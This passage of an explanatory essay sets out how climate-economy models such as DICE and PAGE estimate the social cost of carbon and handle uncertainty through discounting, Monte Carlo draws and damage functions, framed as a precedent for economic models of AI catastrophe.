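# How climate-economy models handle uncertainty, and what carries over to the economics of AI catastrophe

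## How a climate-economy model turns emissions into a price

An integrated assessment model is a set of equations that links the economy, its greenhouse gas emissions, the warming that follows and the damage that warming does. Economists use such models mainly to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the harm that one more tonne of emissions does, now and in the future, expressed as a single sum in today's money. This sum works as a price. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) gives a middle estimate of $190 per tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) for 2020 emissions, so a rule that prevents a million tonnes has a climate benefit of $190 million. By this measure, an emission cut is worth making if it costs less than $190 a tonne. *A Guide to Macroeconomics and Climate Change* (Bilal and Stock, 2025) explains that the best carbon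 tax equals the social cost of carbon if emissions are the only market failure in the model.

Some papers give the price per tonne of CO2 and others per tonne of carbon. One tonne of carbon makes about 3.67 tonnes of CO2, so $100 per tonne of CO2 is the same price as $367 per tonne of carbon. Even specialists can get this conversion wrong. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* (Tol, 2025) puts the central estimate in the published literature at $200–250 per tonne of carbon, but its abstract converts this to $700–900 per tonne of CO2. Dividing by 3.67 gives the correct figure, about $55–68 per tonne of CO2.

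For more than a decade, US agencies took their figures from three models. DICE (Dynamic Integrated Climate and Economy), by the economist William Nordhaus, combines a standard model of economic growth with a simple model of the climate. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes it as the most widely used model of its kind. Chris Hope developed PAGE (Policy Analysis of the Greenhouse Effect) in 1991 to help European decision-makers judge what extra emissions cost. Richard Tol's FUND (Climate Framework for Uncertainty, Negotiation, and Distribution), from the early 1990s, calculates its total by adding up 14 categories of damage across regions.

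Economists have recently begun to build similar models of advanced artificial intelligence. These models set present gains against some chance of an irreversible catastrophe, and their key inputs rest largely on judgement because no record of such catastrophes exists. Climate economists faced this problem earlier. They weigh the benefits of burning fuel now against damage that lasts for centuries, and they have to extrapolate from a few decades of data to temperatures that no human society has known. They have argued for thirty years about how to do this, which makes their work a precedent for AI, though a loose one in places because climate modellers can at least check the physics against a temperature record.

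### One tonne, from chimney to present value

To price a tonne of CO2, modellers run the whole model twice, once as a baseline and once with a pulse of CO2 added in a chosen year and all other emissions unchanged. The social cost of carbon is the difference in damage between the two runs, discounted to the year of the pulse and divided by the number of tonnes in the pulse. The EPA runs the calculation to 2300.

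The pulse first raises the concentration of CO2 in the air. Unlike methane, which breaks down through chemical reactions in the air, CO2 only moves between air, ocean and living things. Ecosystems and surface waters take up part of the pulse fairly quickly. The rest is removed much more slowly, by mixing into the deep ocean and, later still, by sedimentation, so some of the extra CO2 stays in the air for centuries.

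CO2 in the atmosphere absorbs heat that would otherwise escape to space. How far the surface eventually warms depends on climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that a doubling of CO2 would cause. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives a best estimate of 3°C and at least a 66% chance that it lies between 2.5°C and 4°C. The ocean delays the warming by absorbing heat. A longer delay lowers the carbon price, because discounting shrinks late damage more than early damage. *Climate Change through the Lens of Macroeconomic Modeling* (Fernández-Villaverde, Gillingham and Scheidegger, 2024) draws on work by Simon Dietz and colleagues, which found that most economic models made the delay much too long and so set their carbon prices too low.

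A damage function then turns warming into money. Some researchers build it from the top down, by comparing a country's output in warmer and cooler years. According to Bilal and Stock, these studies typically find that a temporary rise of 1°C cuts output by 1–3% within a year or two. Other researchers work from the bottom up, estimating one kind of harm at a time. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022) did this in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, using a model named GIVE, and estimated the damage at $185 per tonne of CO2. Deaths from changed temperatures account for $90 of that, agriculture for $84 and sea-level rise for only $2; energy use makes up the rest. Any harm that a damage function leaves out is counted as zero. EPA's estimates omit biodiversity loss, ocean acidification and most effects of altered rainfall, among other harms, and EPA concludes that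 they are probably too low.

The model counts the damage as lost consumption. It values harms that have no market price, such as deaths, at the amount people would pay to avoid them. Discounting then converts the yearly losses, which span almost three centuries, into one present value. For a tonne emitted in 2022, the discounted yearly loss in GIVE rises until about 2070 and then falls, because discounting then outpaces the growth of the damage.

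### The Ramsey rule

A dollar lost in a hundred years counts for less than a dollar lost today, for two reasons. People may give less weight to future welfare merely because it is later; the yearly rate at which they mark it down is pure time preference, written ρ. And if people in a hundred years are richer, a dollar will mean less to them. How much less depends on the elasticity of marginal utility, written η: when consumption rises by 1%, the value of an extra dollar falls by about η per cent. The Ramsey rule, which goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey, combines the two into a discount rate:

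*r* = *ρ* + *ηg*

Here *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person. After *t* years of steady growth, consumption is *e*^(*gt*) times its present level, so an extra dollar adds only *e*^(−*ηgt*) times as much welfare as it would today. Pure time preference multiplies that welfare by a further *e*^(−*ρt*). The product of the two factors is *e*^(−(*ρ*+*ηg*)*t*), which is the effect of discounting at the rate *r*.

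EPA sets ρ at 0.2% and η at 1.24 in its middle case. With that η, an extra dollar is worth about 42% as much to a person whose consumption has doubled. If consumption per person grows by 1.5% a year, the discount rate is 0.2 + 1.24 × 1.5 = 2.06%, and $100 of damage a century from now has a present value of about $13. Pure time preference (ρ) alone would reduce the $100 only to $82, so nearly all of the reduction comes from assuming that our descendants will be richer. If growth is only 1% a year, the discount rate falls to 1.44% and the present value rises to $24.

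The discount rate has a large effect on the carbon price. Rennert and colleagues ran GIVE at three near-term discount rates, with the same physics and damage functions. The average price per tonne of CO2 was $80 at 3%, $185 at 2%, and $308 at 1.5%. EPA chose its ρ and η to fit observed interest rates, whereas other economists choose ρ on ethical grounds. In standard models, η also measures risk aversion, and EPA accepts that a value that fits interest rates may be too low to measure risk aversion correctly.

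### Kinds of uncertainty

Almost every number in this chain is uncertain, though not always in the same way. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, uses the term "parameter uncertainty" only for an input that has one true, fixed value nobody knows. The usual example is climate sensitivity, and better science can narrow its range of estimates.

Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which equations a model should use. One model may assume that a warmer year lowers the level of output, and another that it slows the growth of output, so that the loss compounds for as long as the warming lasts. Bilal and Stock describe a 2015 test by Frances Moore and Delavane Diaz, who tried both assumptions with damage estimates from the same earlier study. They got $33 per tonne of CO2 when warming affected the level of output and $220 when it affected growth. A researcher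 who varied only the parameters of the first model would miss this uncertainty about its equations.

Cai uses "risk" to mean shocks that arrive over time, such as a slump in productivity or the collapse of an ice sheet. Even someone who knew the exact yearly probability of a collapse could not predict when it would happen. A shock can come in any year, and governments can change policy after it does, whereas an unknown parameter keeps the same value throughout. Cai also includes scenario uncertainty, which covers the paths of population, technology and emissions that modellers feed in from outside the model.

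The vocabulary for uncertainty is not settled. Bilal and Stock use "risk" for anything with a known probability distribution, whether or not it unfolds over time, and "deep uncertainty" for cases where nobody knows the probabilities. Their examples of deep uncertainty include how fast the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets will melt and how 3°C of warming would affect ecosystems.

### Monte Carlo propagation

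The simplest way to use a model is to choose one value for every input and calculate one answer, which is called deterministic calibration. Monte Carlo propagation instead runs the model many times. Modellers first give each uncertain input a probability distribution, based on data or expert opinion. A computer then picks a random value for each of these inputs from its distribution, so likely values come up more often than unlikely ones. Each full set of values is called a draw. The computer runs the baseline and the pulse with that draw, records the social cost of carbon, and starts again with a new draw. EPA repeated this 10,000 times for each combination of damage function and discount rate. The results form a distribution that shows which prices are common and which are rare.

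Modellers cannot always draw the inputs independently. If climate sensitivity is high, the world should already have warmed more than it has, unless the ocean has also taken up more heat. FaIR, the climate model that EPA and GIVE both use, accounts for this with 2,237 sets of parameter values. The values in each set are consistent with one another and with past temperatures.

The method carries uncertainty about inputs through to the price, but only within one set of equations and using distributions that researchers must choose. Bilal and Stock find it practical but unsatisfying because each run is deterministic, so the method does not show how people should decide when they do not know which draw of the inputs is correct.

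A regulator still needs one number from these thousands of results, and the choice of summary matters when the distribution is lopsided. Suppose a model gives $20 per tonne with a probability of 45%, $50 with 35% and $400 with 20%. The mode, or most likely value, is $20, and the median, or middle value, is $50. The mean, which weights each value by its probability, is 0.45 × $20 + 0.35 × $50 + 0.20 × $400 = $106.50, and three quarters of that comes from the least likely outcome, $400.

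Real distributions of climate sensitivity are skewed in the same direction, though less strongly. The figures below, in degrees Celsius, compare the distribution in FaIR with the one that US agencies used from 2010.

| Distribution | Mode | Median | Mean | Value with a 5% chance of being exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaIR | 2.78 | 2.95 | 3.18 | 5.03 |
| Earlier US distribution | 2.34 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 7.14 |

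The medians are almost equal, but the earlier distribution has a longer upper tail, which raises its mean. An analyst choosing a single "best" value from it could have defended anything from 2.3°C to 3.5°C.

Carbon price estimates are lopsided too. The 10,000 draws of Rennert and colleagues have a mean of $185 per tonne of CO2, and 90% of them fall between $44 and $413, a range that extends $141 below the mean and $228 above it. Estimates across the whole literature are even more lopsided. Tol finds that published estimates are most concentrated at $25–50 per tonne of carbon ($7–14 per tonne of CO2), while their weighted mean is $207 per tonne of carbon ($56 per tonne of CO2). That spread partly reflects disagreement among researchers about discounting and damage, so it is not a probability distribution in the same sense as a set of draws from one model.

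Governments normally use the mean, because cost-benefit analysis compares expected gains with expected costs and should count a small chance of a very large loss. From 2010, US agencies published a high value alongside their averages. It was the 95th percentile of results at a 3% discount rate, included as a rough allowance for the risk aversion their models left out.

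## The DICE model and its single best values

Nordhaus normally runs DICE deterministically, whereas US agencies drew climate sensitivity at random when they ran it. In *Projections and Uncertainties About Climate Change* (2016), he sets each uncertain input at its mean and calls the result the "best guess". This gives one path for the economy and the climate, with one carbon price for each year.

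### The planner's problem

In DICE, an imaginary planner runs the world economy for several centuries in five-year steps. At each step the planner decides how much output to consume rather than invest, and what share of emissions to eliminate. This share is the emissions control rate, *μ*. The planner's aim is to make total welfare, *W*, as large as possible:

*W* = Σ *L*(*t*) × [*c*(*t*)^(1−*η*) / (1−*η*)] × *Π*(*t*)

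Here *L* is population, *c* is consumption per person and *η* is the elasticity of marginal utility from the Ramsey rule. *Π* is the weight on welfare at time *t*, and it shrinks as *t* grows because of pure time preference. Nordhaus chose *ρ* and *η* so that the model reproduces market returns on capital, whereas the British government's Stern Review chose its rate on ethical grounds.

The output left for consumption and investment is

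*Q* = (1 − *Λ*)(1 − *Ω*) × *A* × *K*^0.3 × *L*^0.7

where *K* is capital and *A* is productivity. The modeller fixes the paths of population and productivity in advance. *Ω* is the share of output lost to climate damage, and *Λ* is the share spent on abatement, meaning cuts in emissions.

In DICE-2023, the version by Barrage and Nordhaus, the damage function is *Ω* = 0.003467 × *T*², where *Ω* is the fraction of output lost and *T* is warming since 1765 in degrees Celsius. Doubling the warming therefore quadruples the damage, from 3.1% of output at 3°C to 12.5% at 6°C.

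The abatement cost is *Λ* = *θμ*^2.6, where *θ* is the cost of eliminating all emissions. *θ* falls from 11% of output in 2020 to 2.7% by 2100. The exponent makes the last cuts much more expensive than the first, so halving emissions in 2020 would have cost only 1.8% of output. Avoiding the last tonne costs as much as using the "backstop", a clean technology that could replace all fossil fuels and is priced at $515 per tonne of CO2 in 2050. For a smaller cut, the cost of avoiding one more tonne is the backstop price times *μ*^1.6. The optimal control rate *μ* for 2050 is 39%, which gives $515 × 0.39^1.6, or about $114, close to the $115 carbon price that Barrage and Nordhaus report for that year.

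Nordhaus does not need a separate pulse run to find the social cost of carbon, because the optimisation already produces it. When a computer solves a problem of this kind, it also calculates shadow prices, which measure how much *W* would change if a quantity in the model changed by one unit. The social cost of carbon is the welfare lost through one more tonne of emissions, *E*, divided by the welfare gained from one more dollar of consumption, *C*:

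social cost of carbon = −(∂*W*/∂*E*) / (∂*W*/∂*C*)

The units of welfare cancel, leaving dollars per tonne. On the optimal path, the planner cuts emissions until avoiding one more tonne would cost as much as the harm that tonne would do, so the carbon price equals the social cost of carbon. Nordhaus lists both in the online appendix to the 2016 study, and they match to the cent, at $35.30 per tonne of CO2 in 2020 and $87.54 in 2050.

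### From DICE-2007 to DICE-2023

DICE's central values have changed a good deal between versions. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (Keen, Lenton and colleagues, 2021) lists the damage functions of earlier versions. *Rolling the DICE* (2008), a critique of the model, gives the optimal carbon tax in DICE-2007 as starting at $42 per tonne of carbon, or about $11 per tonne of CO2.

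| | DICE-2007 | DICE-2016R2 | DICE-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage coefficient | 0.00284 | 0.00227 | 0.00347 |
| Output lost at 3°C | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| Output lost at 6°C | 9.3% | 8.2% | 12.5% |
| Optimal carbon price, per tonne of CO2 | $11 at the start | $35 in 2020 | $50 in 2020 |
| Warming on the optimal path | about 3.5°C in the long run | 3.5°C in 2100 | 2.6°C in 2100 |

Each version of DICE gives its price in its own base-year dollars, so inflation accounts for a small part of the rise. Discounting accounts for some of the rest. According to Cai, Nordhaus used an *η* of 2 in DICE-2007 and 1.45 in DICE-2016, and a lower *η* reduces the discount rate when consumption is growing.

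DICE's estimate of climate damage fell between 2007 and 2016 partly because Nordhaus corrected an error. The 2013 version relied on a survey by Richard Tol that contained numerical mistakes. Nordhaus and Andrew Moffat collected the estimates again, found 36 usable ones in 27 studies, fitted a curve to them and added 25% for harms that the studies left out.

For DICE-2023, Barrage and Nordhaus built the 3.1% loss at 3°C from three parts. Published studies supply 1.6 percentage points, an estimate of tipping points by Simon Dietz and colleagues adds 1 point, and Barrage and Nordhaus's judgement about missing harms adds 0.5. They describe the new coefficient as almost twice the one in DICE-2016, though it is only about 1.5 times the DICE-2016 value in the table. They also let the planner cut methane and other gases as well as industrial CO2, and they replaced the carbon cycle with one in which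 oceans and land absorb a smaller share of emissions as the total grows.

The optimum of 2.6°C is still above the 2°C limit in the Paris Agreement. *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset* (Bauer et al., 2024) remarks that this mismatch has cast doubt on the authority of such models. But compared with current policy, the optimal path raises the present value of world consumption by $120 trillion and the 2°C path by $107 trillion. The $13 trillion difference is only about 0.2% of the total present value. With a constant discount rate of 2%, or with a damage function three times as steep, the 2°C target passes the cost-benefit test.

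### What a single run offers and what it hides

Single values are useful mainly because they make it practical to search for the best policy. Rennert and colleagues ran GIVE on thousands of draws but, as Bauer et al. point out, did not find the emissions cuts that best balance costs and benefits. Optimizing policy for every draw is slow. Nordhaus estimated that reliable Monte Carlo results would need about 10 million runs of DICE-2016R2, at roughly five seconds each. Optimizing each draw separately would also produce a different policy for each one. Finding the one policy that does best across all draws requires another kind of model, such as DSICE, a stochastic extension of DICE.

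A deterministic model is also easy to inspect. Barrage and Nordhaus solved 11 scenarios in 12 seconds on a desktop computer and published their code. Anyone can change one equation, run the model again and attribute the whole difference to that change. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues note that when Dietz and colleagues criticised the slow warming in earlier versions and suggested a remedy, Barrage and Nordhaus adopted it. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) stays close to DICE-2023 to isolate how adding artificial intelligence changes the projections.

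With a single value for each input, DICE shows only one future. In the current-policy run of DICE-2023, warming reaches 3.6°C in 2100 and damage takes 4.4% of output, but these figures don't show how likely a much worse result is. Using means lets rare high values raise each input a little, but it leaves out the extra harm when an input turns out high, because damage rises with the square of warming. If warming is equally likely to be 2°C or 4°C, the DICE-2023 damage function gives a 3.1% loss at the average of 3°C, but the losses at 2°C and 4°C average 3.5%.

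A single path also doesn't show which numbers are unreliable. Barrage and Nordhaus compared the 1992 version of DICE with later figures. Its projection of 1.17°C of warming by 2015 was almost exactly right, but it projected world output of $109 trillion in 2100, compared with $774 trillion in the 2023 draft. They call the record on output "a complete disaster", though part of the gap comes from a change in how economists convert currencies.

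*Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* also describes the planner as having perfect foresight. The planner sets savings and emission cuts already knowing what abatement will cost and how much harm warming will do, which is more than any government could know.

### How Nordhaus handled uncertainty

Nordhaus's simplest method for dealing with these problems is a sensitivity table, which shows the result when one assumption changes and the rest stay the same. In DICE-2023, the social cost of carbon for 2020 is $50 per tonne of CO2 on the optimal path. A constant discount rate of 5% gives $32, 2% gives $176 and 1% gives $485. The steeper damage function, which Barrage and Nordhaus took from work by Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner, gives $124. A table like this shows which assumptions matter, but not how likely each one is.

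For DICE-2016R2, Nordhaus gave probability distributions to five inputs: climate sensitivity, productivity growth, the damage coefficient, the carbon cycle and the rate at which the economy becomes less carbon-intensive. He divided each distribution into five equally likely parts, took one value from each part and ran all 3,125 combinations, which took about two hours. To check this shortcut, he fitted a formula to the 3,125 results and used it to calculate results for a million random draws. The averages hardly changed, and the measures of spread changed by at most 7%.

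The figures below come from the Nordhaus appendix and assume almost no climate policy.

| Result | Best guess | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social cost of carbon in 2015, per tonne of CO2 | $29.97 | $24.47 | $33.62 |
| Warming in 2100 | 4.10°C | 4.08°C | 4.17°C |
| Climate damage in 2100, share of output | 3.8% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| World output in 2100 | $759 trillion | $766 trillion | $1,140 trillion |

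Nordhaus asked whether the best guess was a reasonable approximation and answered "sometimes yes, sometimes no". It works well for temperature but badly for output, where small differences in growth compound over 85 years. The mean carbon price is 12% above the best guess in this analysis and 15% above in the main paper, where the mean is $34.50. The gap almost disappears if the planner can adjust policy to each combination of inputs, since stronger policy limits the harm in the worst cases.

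That last result assumes that the planner learns the truth at the start. Nordhaus tested this assumption in a smaller experiment with 32 combinations. The planner had to follow a single carbon price until 2050 and learned the truth only then. The best price for 2015 rose from $34 to $36, so he considered the simpler method reasonably accurate for DICE, but he warned that sharp discontinuities in the model could change the answer.

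His case for the central run is therefore fairly strong within DICE. The most direct comparison outside DICE is with GIVE, whose mean of $185 at a near-term rate of 2% is close to the $176 from DICE-2023 at a constant 2%. Barrage and Nordhaus cite this similarity as evidence that discounting explains most of the disagreement between recent estimates. The similarity is weaker evidence that random draws make little difference, because the models also have different damage functions, and the effects of the models' differences could cancel out.

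In DICE-2023, Barrage and Nordhaus moved part of the uncertainty into the discount rate. They replaced pure time preference with an adjusted rate:

adjusted rate = *ρ* − ½*η*²*σ*²*t* + *βπ*

The middle term reflects uncertainty about long-run growth. Barrage and Nordhaus set *σ*, the standard deviation of average growth, at 1 percentage point a year. If *η* is about 1, the term lowers the discount rate by half a percentage point after a century. The final term treats abatement as a risky investment. If damage is a share of output, cutting emissions saves the most money in futures where people are rich, so investors would want a higher return, as they do on shares. The risk premium on investment in general, *π*, is 5%, and the "climate beta", *β*, is the portion of that risk that abatement carries. They chose a *β* of 0.5, which adds 2.5 percentage points to the rate.

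In the near term, the adjustment for risk raises the discount rate and lowers the carbon price. These effects depend heavily on *β*. The paper acknowledges that the evidence for the value of *β* is thin, and that a deterministic model with such corrections cannot fully represent uncertainty.

### Damage at extreme warming

All of these exercises keep the quadratic damage function, which many critics consider far too mild at high temperatures. Keen and colleagues object that in the 2016 version, 6°C of warming reduces output by only about 8%, in a world the model projects to be many times richer than today's. They cite research on heat and humidity which projects that conditions in Jakarta would be permanently fatal for humans at 3.8°C of warming, and that even New York would have 55 deadly days a year at 5.5°C. They conclude that economists should stop using DICE to assess climate risk.

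They also dispute how Nordhaus justified a smooth curve. He cited a 2008 survey of tipping points by Timothy Lenton and colleagues, which he read as finding no critical tipping points within 300 years unless warming reached 3°C. Lenton also co-wrote the critique, which explains that the 300 years are how long an ice sheet takes to melt after it has tipped. The survey put the threshold for the Greenland ice sheet at only 1–2°C.

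The economist Martin Weitzman proposed a different damage curve. According to Cai, Weitzman added a term with a high exponent, so that damage stays close to the DICE values at low levels of warming but reaches 50% of output at 6°C. There are few data to decide between the two curves, because nobody has observed an economy at that level of warming.

Barrage and Nordhaus accept part of the criticism. They put a "warning label" on their damage function, which they fitted to estimates for 1–4°C of warming, but reply that their scenarios stay within this range for the first 100 years. They have also added an allowance for tipping points, which earlier versions of DICE lacked.

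This reply is a stronger defense of the central run than of the analysis of uncertainty. Even in Barrage and Nordhaus's own draft, warming under current policy reaches 5.4°C by 2150, though discounting gives losses that late little weight. In the 3,125 runs of the 2016 version, median warming in 2100 was 4.08°C, so more than half of those runs ended the century at temperatures for which they now say their damage function is not well suited.

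## How the PAGE model runs thousands of draws, and why its average exceeds its best guess

Chris Hope designed PAGE to work with random inputs throughout, whereas Nordhaus built DICE around a central run and added random inputs later. Hope argues in *The Marginal Impact of CO2 from PAGE2002* (Hope, 2006) that a single best guess "could be dangerously misleading" because every aspect of climate change is so uncertain. PAGE therefore normally produces a distribution of carbon prices. The Stern Review of 2006 based its damage estimates on PAGE2002, and Hope later revised the model as PAGE09.

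A "best guess" can mean a run with every input at its most likely value, or one with every input at its mean. PAGE's average over thousands of draws is higher than the result of either run, sometimes two or three times as high.

### A simulation with 31 uncertain inputs

Unlike DICE, PAGE only calculates the warming and damage that follow from a path of emissions the user enters. To judge a stricter policy, the user has to run the model again with lower emissions and compare the results. In *The Social Cost of CO2 from the PAGE09 Model* (Hope, 2011), the present value of damage up to 2200 averages about $400 trillion with no climate policy and about $80 trillion if emissions peak in 2016 and then fall by 5% a year. Neither result shows whether a third policy would be better still. But because PAGE doesn't search for the best policy, each draw needs only one pass through the equations, so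 thousands of draws are practical.

PAGE2002 divides the world into eight regions, with the European Union as the reference region. It calculates results for ten dates from 2001 to 2200, a year apart at first and 50 years apart at the end. Economic growth, population and emissions come from outside the model and stay the same in every draw. The Stern Review took them from A2, an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change scenario that assumes no climate policy.

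The full model has about 80 uncertain inputs, of which 31 affect the social cost of carbon. Hope gives each a triangular distribution, defined by a minimum, a mode and a maximum. Probability rises linearly from the minimum to the mode, falls linearly to the maximum, and is zero outside that range. The mean is the average of these three numbers, so it is higher than the mode if the maximum is further from the mode than the minimum is.

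| Input in PAGE2002 | Minimum | Mode | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity (°C) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Economic loss in the EU at 2.5°C (% of output) | −0.1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Non-economic loss in the EU at 2.5°C (% of output) | 0 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| Damage exponent | 1 | 1.3 | 3 | 1.77 |
| Warming at which a discontinuity becomes possible (°C) | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Added chance of a discontinuity per further degree (percentage points) | 1 | 10 | 20 | 10.3 |
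| Loss in the EU if a discontinuity happens (% of output) | 5 | 10 | 20 | 11.7 |

Economic losses are those already counted in output, such as poorer harvests. Non-economic losses are harms to health and ecosystems, expressed in money. A discontinuity is a large, abrupt change such as the loss of the Greenland ice sheet. The Stern Review kept most of these ranges but lowered the maximum climate sensitivity to 4.5°C.

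Hope chooses the draws by Latin hypercube sampling. This method divides each input's distribution into as many equally likely slices as there are draws, takes one value from each slice, and combines the values of different inputs at random. It covers the unlikely ends of each range more evenly than purely random drawing.

### From one draw to a loss of income

Within a draw, PAGE2002 first calculates how much CO2 stays in the air, how much heat it traps and how quickly each region warms. For each region and each kind of loss, the damage as a share of output is then

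loss = *W* × (*T*/2.5)^*n* × (1 − *a*)

Here *W* is the loss at 2.5°C, *n* is the damage exponent and *a* is the share of the damage that adaptation prevents. *T* is the region's warming above the level it can tolerate without harm. In the default settings, rich regions tolerate 2°C of warming without economic loss and avoid 90% of the economic losses from warming beyond that. Poorer regions tolerate no warming and avoid half of their economic losses. All regions avoid a quarter of their non-economic losses.

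With every input at its mode, 5°C of warming costs the European Union about 1.4% of output, nearly all of it non-economic. Raising only the exponent, from 1.3 to 3, increases the loss to 4.3%. In India and South East Asia, the modal loss at a given temperature before adaptation is twice the EU's, and adaptation is weaker, so 5°C of warming costs about 4.1% of output with every input at its mode.

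These regional differences become very large by 2200. *Calculating the Social Cost of Carbon* (Hope and Newbery, 2007) estimates a 5% chance that climate change lowers income per person that year by more than 10% in the rich countries of the OECD. In India and South East Asia, the average loss is 27%, with a 5% chance of a loss above 69%. Even after a 69% loss, people there would be more than five times as rich as in 2001, because scenario A2 assumes strong growth everywhere.

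PAGE2002 adds the risk of a discontinuity separately. Above a threshold temperature *D*, the expected loss is

expected loss = (*T* − *D*) × *p* × *L*

where *T* is now global warming, *p* is the added chance per degree and *L* is the loss if the discontinuity happens. With modal values, 7°C of warming is two degrees above the threshold, so the chance is 20%. A 20% chance of losing 10% of output gives an expected loss of 2%, and PAGE2002 subtracts that 2% from output. No draw ever contains an actual collapse.

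To find the social cost of carbon, Hope cut CO2 emissions in 2001 by a tenth, or 800 million tonnes of carbon, and ran each draw with and without the cut. The present value of damage fell by $15.5 billion on average, which is $19 per tonne of carbon, or about $5 per tonne of CO2. He used a pure time preference of 3% a year, while the Stern Review used 0.1%, which is one reason its figure was much higher, at $85 per tonne of CO2.

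### How firm the ranges are

Some of these ranges rest on very little evidence. Dietz, Hope and Patmore (2007), in *Some Economics of 'Dangerous' Climate Change*, call the discontinuity formula a "genuine guesstimate". They also note that modellers often build distributions from the best guesses of several studies. This method leaves out the uncertainty within each study, so the spread of results is probably too narrow.

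Ackerman, Stanton, Hope et al. (2009), in *Did the Stern Review underestimate US and global climate damages?*, found "essentially no evidence" bearing directly on the damage exponent. They raised the exponent's minimum to 1.5 and its most likely value to 2.25, lowered the most likely discontinuity threshold from 5°C to 3°C, and doubled the most likely increase in the probability of a discontinuity per degree. Without adaptation, mean world damage in 2100 rose from 3.4% to 6.4% of output. Most of the increase came from discontinuities, whose expected cost rose from 0.3% to 2.6%.

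The revised exponents and thresholds all lie within the ranges that the Stern Review used. Modellers can therefore nearly double the average of thousands of draws without new data, by shifting probability from one part of a range to another.

### The distributions from PAGE2002 and PAGE09

PAGE09 uses the lower discontinuity thresholds and the higher probabilities. It also raises the damage exponent, which now has a minimum of 1.5, a mode of 2 and a maximum of 3. It calculates climate sensitivity from two other random inputs, which gives climate sensitivity a long upper tail that reaches almost 7°C. Even pure time preference and the elasticity of marginal utility vary from draw to draw.

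Hope (2011), in *New Insights from the PAGE09 Model*, ran each version 100,000 times. The results below are in dollars per tonne of CO2. The two means are not directly comparable, because PAGE09 also uses a different growth scenario and values damage from the standpoint of an average EU resident.

| | PAGE2002 with the Stern Review's inputs | PAGE09 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $81 | $106 |
| Median | $62 | $51 |
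| 75th percentile | $102 | $99 |
| Range from 5th to 95th percentile | $16–208 | $12–290 |
| Standard deviation | $69 | $270 |
| Highest values | about $1,000 | about $10,000 |

In PAGE09, more than three quarters of the draws give a price below the mean. The highest 1% of draws average about $2,280 per tonne and account for about a fifth of the mean. Without them, the mean falls to $84 and the standard deviation to $111.

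This tail comes from a change in how the model handles discontinuities. For each draw, PAGE09 picks a random number between 0 and 1 and triggers a discontinuity once the calculated probability exceeds that number, whereas PAGE2002 spreads the risk thinly over all draws. The damage then builds up over decades and is permanent. In most draws, extra CO2 doesn't change the date of the discontinuity. But in about 300 of the 10,000 draws in Hope's other 2011 paper, it brought the discontinuity forward, for example from 2100 to 2075, and the cost per tonne was enormous.

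The length of this tail depends partly on the size of the pulse. Hope added 100 billion tonnes of CO2, more than two and a half years of world emissions in the model. A pulse of one billion tonnes would bring the discontinuity forward in roughly a hundredth as many draws, but the cost per tonne in each of those draws would be about a hundred times as large. The mean would stay about the same, while the highest values and the standard deviation would rise. The mean is therefore more meaningful than the other two, though it is hard to estimate when a few draws determine much of its value.

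### How many draws are enough

If Hope ran the model again with new draws, he would get a slightly different mean. The standard error measures the typical size of this sampling noise:

standard error = *s* / √*N*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the results and *N* is the number of draws. About 95% of the time, the estimated mean will be within two standard errors of the value that an unlimited number of draws would give. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many draws. With the standard deviations above, the standard errors per tonne of CO2 are:

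| Number of draws | PAGE2002 | PAGE09 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2.19 | $8.54 |
| 10,000 | $0.69 | $2.70 |
| 100,000 | $0.22 | $0.85 |

PAGE2002 needs about 18,500 draws to estimate the mean to within $1 with 95% confidence, and PAGE09 needs about 280,000. These figures assume independent draws, and Latin hypercube sampling usually needs somewhat fewer.

PAGE09 needs so many draws because the rare, high-cost ones have a large effect on the mean. A set of 1,000 draws should contain about ten from the top 1%, but by chance it might easily contain seven or thirteen, and either would move the mean by almost $7. Sampling noise may also explain why the Stern Review reported $85 when Hope's 100,000 draws gave $81. If the Review's figure came from 1,000 draws, the number that Dietz and colleagues used, a $4 difference would not be surprising.

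More draws make the average more precise, but they cannot correct a badly chosen range.

### Why averaging raises the result

A small example shows why the average over draws exceeds the result of a single run. Suppose warming has a 30% chance of being 2°C, a 50% chance of being 3°C and a 20% chance of being 6°C, and that damage is the cube of warming.

A run at the mode uses 3°C and gives damage of 3³ = 27. Mean warming is 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.3°C, so a run at the mean gives 3.3³ = 35.9. But the mean of the damage itself is

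0.3 × 8 + 0.5 × 27 + 0.2 × 216 = 59.1

The increase from 27 to 35.9 comes from the lopsided distribution, which puts the mean above the mode, and the further increase to 59.1 comes from the curved damage function. Moving from 3°C to 6°C adds 189 to the damage, while moving from 3°C to 2°C subtracts only 19, so the hot outcome raises the average far more than the cool one lowers it. The general result is called Jensen's inequality.

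Either effect can occur alone. If damage were proportional to warming, a run at the mean of 3.3°C would give the average damage exactly. In the earlier DICE example, warming was equally likely to be 2°C or 4°C, a symmetrical distribution, so curvature alone raised the average loss.

The size of the curvature effect depends heavily on the exponent. In the original example, average damage is 64% higher than damage at mean warming with an exponent of 3, but would be only 3% higher with PAGE2002's modal exponent of 1.3.

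Risk aversion raises the cost further. Suppose each unit of damage in the example costs 0.2% of consumption, so that people keep 98.4%, 94.6% or 56.8% of what they would otherwise have. The average loss is 11.8%. But a dollar is worth more to people who have lost a lot, so the bad outcome reduces average welfare by more than its share of the lost money. If the elasticity of marginal utility (*η*) is 1, welfare is the logarithm of consumption. The certain level of consumption that people would find equally good is then

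0.984^0.3 × 0.946^0.5 × 0.568^0.2 = 0.864

which is a loss of 13.6%. If *η* is 3, the equivalent loss is 18.0%.

### The same model run four ways

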